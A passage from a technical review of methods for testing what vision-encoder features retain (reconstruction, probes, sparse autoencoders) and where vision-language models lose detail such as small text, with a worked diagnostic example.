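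Dividing that difference by the MSE of the mean image gives the share of pixel variance that the decoder can predict from the features. If the mean image has a PSNR of 12 decibels, this share is about 81% for DINOv2, for which Yu and colleagues measured a PSNR of 19.2 decibels. For MAE, at 29.4 decibels, it is about 98%.

This share can still include guesses, such as colouring a region green when the features identify it only as grass. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of the measure that excludes what another variable already provides. To apply it to colour, a tester can train one decoder on grey copies of the photographs and another on the grey copies plus the features. The difference between their colour errors measures what the features add beyond a guess from the grey copy. For lettering, both decoders could receive a copy with the text blurred out.

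Onoo and colleagues propose that features represent a signal whenever a chosen readout recovers that signal from them, regardless of which image produced the features. They contrast this with the causal view, in which features represent the input that caused them. Their definition can account for mistakes, because when someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the brain activity represents a snake. It is less suitable for judging an encoder, because changing the readout changes what the features represent. If one decoder reconstructs a red stop sign from the features of a green one, and a second decoder reconstructs a green sign, the same features represent both a red sign and a green sign.

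Their experiments suggest another useful measurement: how much noise the features can take before recovery fails. In the lower layers of VGG19, they added noise until the features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals, and could still recover the images with a pixel correlation above 0.9. They saw similar robustness in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP. A detail that survives this much noise does not depend on tiny differences between features, so a downstream system has a better chance of using it. Repeating the test for single details, such as one word on a sign, would show which details the encoder stores robustly.

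### When a detail is missing

A reconstruction gives a lower bound on what the features contain. The usable information is how much the features improve the best prediction a decoder can make. With squared error, the best prediction without features is always the mean image, so allowing more powerful decoders can only increase the usable information. With other losses, more powerful decoders may also make better predictions without the features, so the usable information can shrink.

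Fine detail is probably also the last thing a decoder learns. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) found that autoencoders trained on squared error first learned the components of an image that account for most of the pixel variance, and learned the rest exponentially more slowly. In photographs, the high-variance components are mostly broad, smooth patterns, and the low-variance ones are mostly edges and texture. Balestriero and LeCun trained the encoder and decoder together, but a decoder for frozen features minimises the same loss and may well learn in the same order. If it does, a blurred reconstruction could mean only that the decoder's training stopped too soon.

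To show that a detail is lost, a tester needs two images that differ in that detail but have the same features after rounding. Many systems store features as 16-bit numbers, so if changing a digit on a sign alters the features by less than the rounding error, a system that receives them cannot distinguish the two signs. If the features differ by more than that, they retain the detail in some form, and the decoder failed to reconstruct it.

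A tester doesn't need this comparison if resizing has already erased the detail. A layer that outputs far fewer numbers than it takes in must also lose some information, but a tester can't tell from the counts which details are lost.

### Reconstruction, recognition and generation

Of the three encoders that Zheng and colleagues compared, MAE had the best reconstructions but the lowest linear-probe accuracy, 68.0% against 84.5% for DINOv2. The SD-VAE, whose encoder was trained only to reconstruct images, reaches about 8%.

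The encoders also rank differently for image generation than for reconstruction. Zheng and colleagues trained generators on each encoder's features and report an FID (lower is better) of 16.14 for MAE, 6.69 for SigLIP 2 and 4.81 for DINOv2. When they trained the decoders to tolerate noisy tokens, the figures fell to 8.38, 4.93 and 4.28. This closed almost two thirds of the gap between MAE and DINOv2, so much of MAE's apparent weakness came from a decoder that could not handle the generator's imperfect tokens.

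Singh and colleagues compared 27 encoders and found that linear-probe accuracy was a good predictor of generation quality in a representation autoencoder, with an absolute correlation of 0.81, but there were large exceptions. For example, WebSSL and DINOv2-B have nearly the same probe accuracy (84.1% and 83.9%), but their generation FIDs were 8.60 and 3.75 after the same short training.

The best predictor of image quality also depends on how the generator uses the encoder. In REPA, the generator works on the codes of an ordinary VAE, and its middle layers learn to match the encoder's features. In this setup, the pattern of similarity between patches predicted image quality best, with a correlation of 0.89, while higher probe accuracy went with slightly worse images. In the representation autoencoder, the same measure of patch similarity had a correlation of only 0.13 with image quality.

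Balestriero and LeCun offer an explanation for the gap between reconstruction and recognition. They split the images of TinyImagenet, a small version of ImageNet, into components ordered by how much pixel variance each explains. A classifier trained on only the top components, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on only the bottom components, which explain 20%, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap.) So the components that matter most for pixel error were not the most useful for recognising objects.

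They analyse the conflict with a linear encoder that turns an image of D numbers into K features. Training minimises

classification error + λ · reconstruction error

The encoder keeps the K directions that best predict the labels when λ is 0, and the K directions with the most pixel variance when λ is very large. If these directions differ and K is small, improving one task harms the other. The two tasks were largely aligned for pictures without a background, even when K was 20% of D, but for TinyImagenet, alignment grew in proportion to K and was complete only at K = D.

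A ViT-B/16 outputs as many numbers as it takes in, so by this count it has room for both kinds of information. The theory covers linear encoders and may not carry over to transformers, but later results agree with it. Singh and colleagues improved reconstruction by 8 decibels by summing the layers of DINOv3, with almost no change in probe accuracy. Chang and colleagues made images much easier to reconstruct from DINOv3 features but lost about two points of accuracy. Good recognition does not seem to require poor reconstruction in encoders of this size.

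Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recognition. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes and added a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Linear-probe accuracy is also a limited measure of what an encoder's features contain. Balestriero and LeCun cite an increase in MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 70% to 84% when the encoder is fine-tuned. Much of the information MAE needs for recognition may already be in its features in a form a linear classifier cannot use, though the encoder also learns something new during fine-tuning. Their theory attributes MAE's features partly to masking. In the linear case, masking can make features learned for reconstruction more useful for recognition, depending on the mask and the dataset, while adding Gaussian noise to the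 input makes no difference.

### From the encoder to the language model

A vision-language model usually passes the encoder's tokens through a connector, a smaller network that converts them into vectors the language model can take as input. Details can be lost in the connector, or they can reach the language model and not affect its answer.

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the connectors of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a network to predict the encoder's tokens from the connector's output. They also used the embeddings before and after the connector to search for photographs of the same bird species, and measured recall@5, which is how often the five nearest images include a correct match.

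| Model | Tokens × width before | Tokens × width after | Numbers out per number in | Recall@5 before and after | Token reconstruction loss, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.00 | 21.8%, 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.40 | 30.8%, 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.70 | 11.7%, 26.4% | 1.069 |

Li and colleagues listed each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. The two lists overlapped by roughly half for LLaVA and Idefics2, but by only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL. Yet bird retrieval with Qwen2.5-VL became more than twice as accurate after the connector. The connector cannot add information about the photograph, so it must have made the species easier to read from the distances between embeddings. A change in neighbours is therefore weak evidence that the connector lost information.

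The reconstruction losses are hard to compare between models. Li and colleagues normalised the embeddings before training. If the loss is an average over the normalised values, as its size suggests, a network that always predicted the mean would have a loss of about 1. LLaVA's loss of 0.087 would then mean that the network recovered over 90% of the variance in the tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL's loss would mean that it learned nothing useful. The Qwen2.5-VL result looks like a failure of the reconstruction network, given how well the connector's output worked for retrieval.

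The choice of reconstruction network also affects the loss. For LLaVA, a simple three-layer network had a reconstruction loss of 0.050 on VizWiz photographs, while a larger transformer had a loss of 0.237. Li and colleagues used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, which may explain some of the higher losses for those models. They acknowledge that they could not separate information lost in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network in their experiments.

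They had more success linking the losses to wrong answers. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with masks that mark where the answer to each question is. For LLaVA, higher loss in the marked patches correlated with lower accuracy, while higher loss elsewhere correlated with higher accuracy. In one example, LLaVA gave the fifth number in the picture as 18 when it was 8, and patches covering the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss, out of 576. For Idefics2, higher loss in any part of the image correlated with lower accuracy, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relationship. These correlations don't establish that the connector caused the errors, since a blurred or cluttered area may be hard both to reconstruct and to read.

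Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, trace the failures of vision-language models on visual tasks mainly to the language model. They gave open-source models six tasks, such as judging depth or choosing which of four labelled points matches a point in another image, and also solved the tasks directly from the encoder's features. The full models did much worse than the encoder's features alone and often scored close to chance.

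Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Probes on the visual representations at every layer of the model were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so the necessary information had passed through the connector and was still available in the language model. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so badly worded questions are an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector. The answer letters the models produced also resembled those they produced without the image.

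The fine-tuning result is less decisive than the probes, because a language model has far more adjustable parameters than a connector and could learn to compensate for a fault elsewhere. The tasks are also weak evidence about small print, because a model can retain easily readable information about depth and still lose the lettering on a label.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also concludes that vision-language models have reliable visual evidence but do not fully use it. Liu et al. used attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant parts of an image, then masked the image to highlight them. This raised accuracy without any training in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The improvement is good evidence that the models did not fully use what they already had, because the masking adds nothing to the image.

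Other work places the fault in the encoder. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tong and others, which found that CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to some visibly different images. Models built on CLIP tend to fail on questions about those differences. This finding and that of *Hidden in plain sight* can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because an encoder may keep depth but lose, say, the direction a dog is facing.

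Near-identical embeddings are also weaker evidence of lost detail than they appear. The comparison uses one embedding per image, but LLaVA receives the patch tokens, which may differ clearly even when the embeddings are similar. A small difference between the embeddings may also be consistent enough for a trained network to detect. Training a probe on the patch tokens to distinguish such images would show whether the differences were available to the language model.

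A capable language model can also make up for some weaknesses in the features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked parts of self-attention in three CLIP-based models, so that the visual tokens contained less information from their surroundings. The language model largely recovered the lost performance, because the missing context was still available in other tokens. It could not have restored a letter that none of the tokens contained. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the encoder combined the details.

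### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe measures the information that linear predictors, a very restricted family, can use. It tests only the property in its labels, such as whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Unlike a reconstruction score, it gives that property full weight even when the digit occupies a few dozen pixels.

A sparse autoencoder looks for the patterns from which the encoder builds its tokens. It approximates each token z as

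z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The vectors dᵢ form a large learned dictionary, b is a constant, and training keeps nearly all the coefficients aᵢ at zero for any one token. A researcher can look at the patches where a coefficient is large and may find, for example, that they contain lettering. That would show that the encoder marks lettering consistently, but not that the features identify each letter. Changing the coefficient and decoding the result would show how its dictionary vector affects the picture.

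| Method | A positive result shows | A negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | This decoder can recover the detail, if controls rule out guessing | A better decoder might recover it |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier can read the chosen property | The property may be present in a more complex form |
| Sparse autoencoder | A recurring pattern has its own direction in the features | The dictionary may be too small or have missed rare details |

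Researchers can use the methods to check one another. For example, if they pass the sparse autoencoder's approximation of the tokens to the pixel decoder, any detail that disappears from the picture was probably in the part of the tokens that the dictionary failed to capture. None of the three methods shows that a downstream model uses the information it detects. To test that, researchers need to change the image or the features and check whether the model's answer changes.

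### Diagnosing a model that misreads small text

Suppose a vision-language model misreads a serial number in a photograph of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels. The digits are 24 pixels tall. The model shrinks the photograph so that its longer side is 336 pixels, and its encoder uses 14-pixel patches.

After resizing, the digits are 24 × 336/1,600 = 5 pixels tall, or about a third of a patch. Wu and colleagues treat any smaller text as illegible. The tester should save the image exactly as it enters the encoder, enlarge it and try to read the number, then run a text-recognition model on it. If neither the tester nor the model can read the number, the likely remedy is a larger input or a crop.

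Comparing two crops of the same area can help distinguish missing detail from a shortage of tokens. One crop is cut from the original photograph, and the other is cut from the 336-pixel version and enlarged. Both give the digits more tokens, but only the crop from the original adds detail. If the model can read the enlarged crop, the small image still contained the number, and the problem arose in the encoder or later. If it can read only the crop from the original, resizing probably removed the number, although the model may also do badly on enlarged images because they differ from its training images.

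To check the features, the tester places random numbers in a few thousand photographs at the same size and trains a probe to identify each digit from the tokens that cover it and their neighbours. These tokens must come from the layer that the connector reads, which is not always the last. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the probe fails, the tester tries a larger one and then earlier layers. If the probe succeeds at an earlier layer, passing that layer's output to the connector as well may help. A pixel decoder trained on images of text can show how the digits are degraded, for example whether they merge or fade into the background.

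Training the same kind of probe again on the connector's output shows whether the digits are still readable there. The experiments on LLaVA showed that the design of the network that does the reading can change the result severalfold, so a drop in accuracy should be confirmed with a second probe design.

To check the language model, the tester changes one digit in the photograph and asks the question again. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models gave the same answer to a classic visual illusion even after an edit had changed the correct answer. It lists reliance on prior knowledge, low resolution and tangled visual features among the causes. Comparing the model's answers on random numbers and familiar words shows how much it relies on guessing. If probes can recover the digits from inside the language model but its answers are wrong, the tester can mask the rest of the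 photograph, then try fine-tuning the language model alone.

The faults may add up across several stages. The following figures are invented to show how a tester might read the results.

| What reads the digits | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Text recognition on the original photograph | 99% |
| Text recognition on the 336-pixel version | 90% |
| Probe on the encoder's tokens | 84% |
| Probe on the connector's output | 82% |
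| The model's own answers | 55% |

The largest drop, 27 points, comes after the connector, so the language model is the first place to look for an improvement. The smaller drops are less certain, because each figure is a lower bound that depends on the network used to read the digits. A better probe might remove the 6-point gap between the resized image and the encoder's tokens. A larger input is still worth trying, since bigger digits are easier to read at every stage and might also lead to fewer mistakes by the language model.
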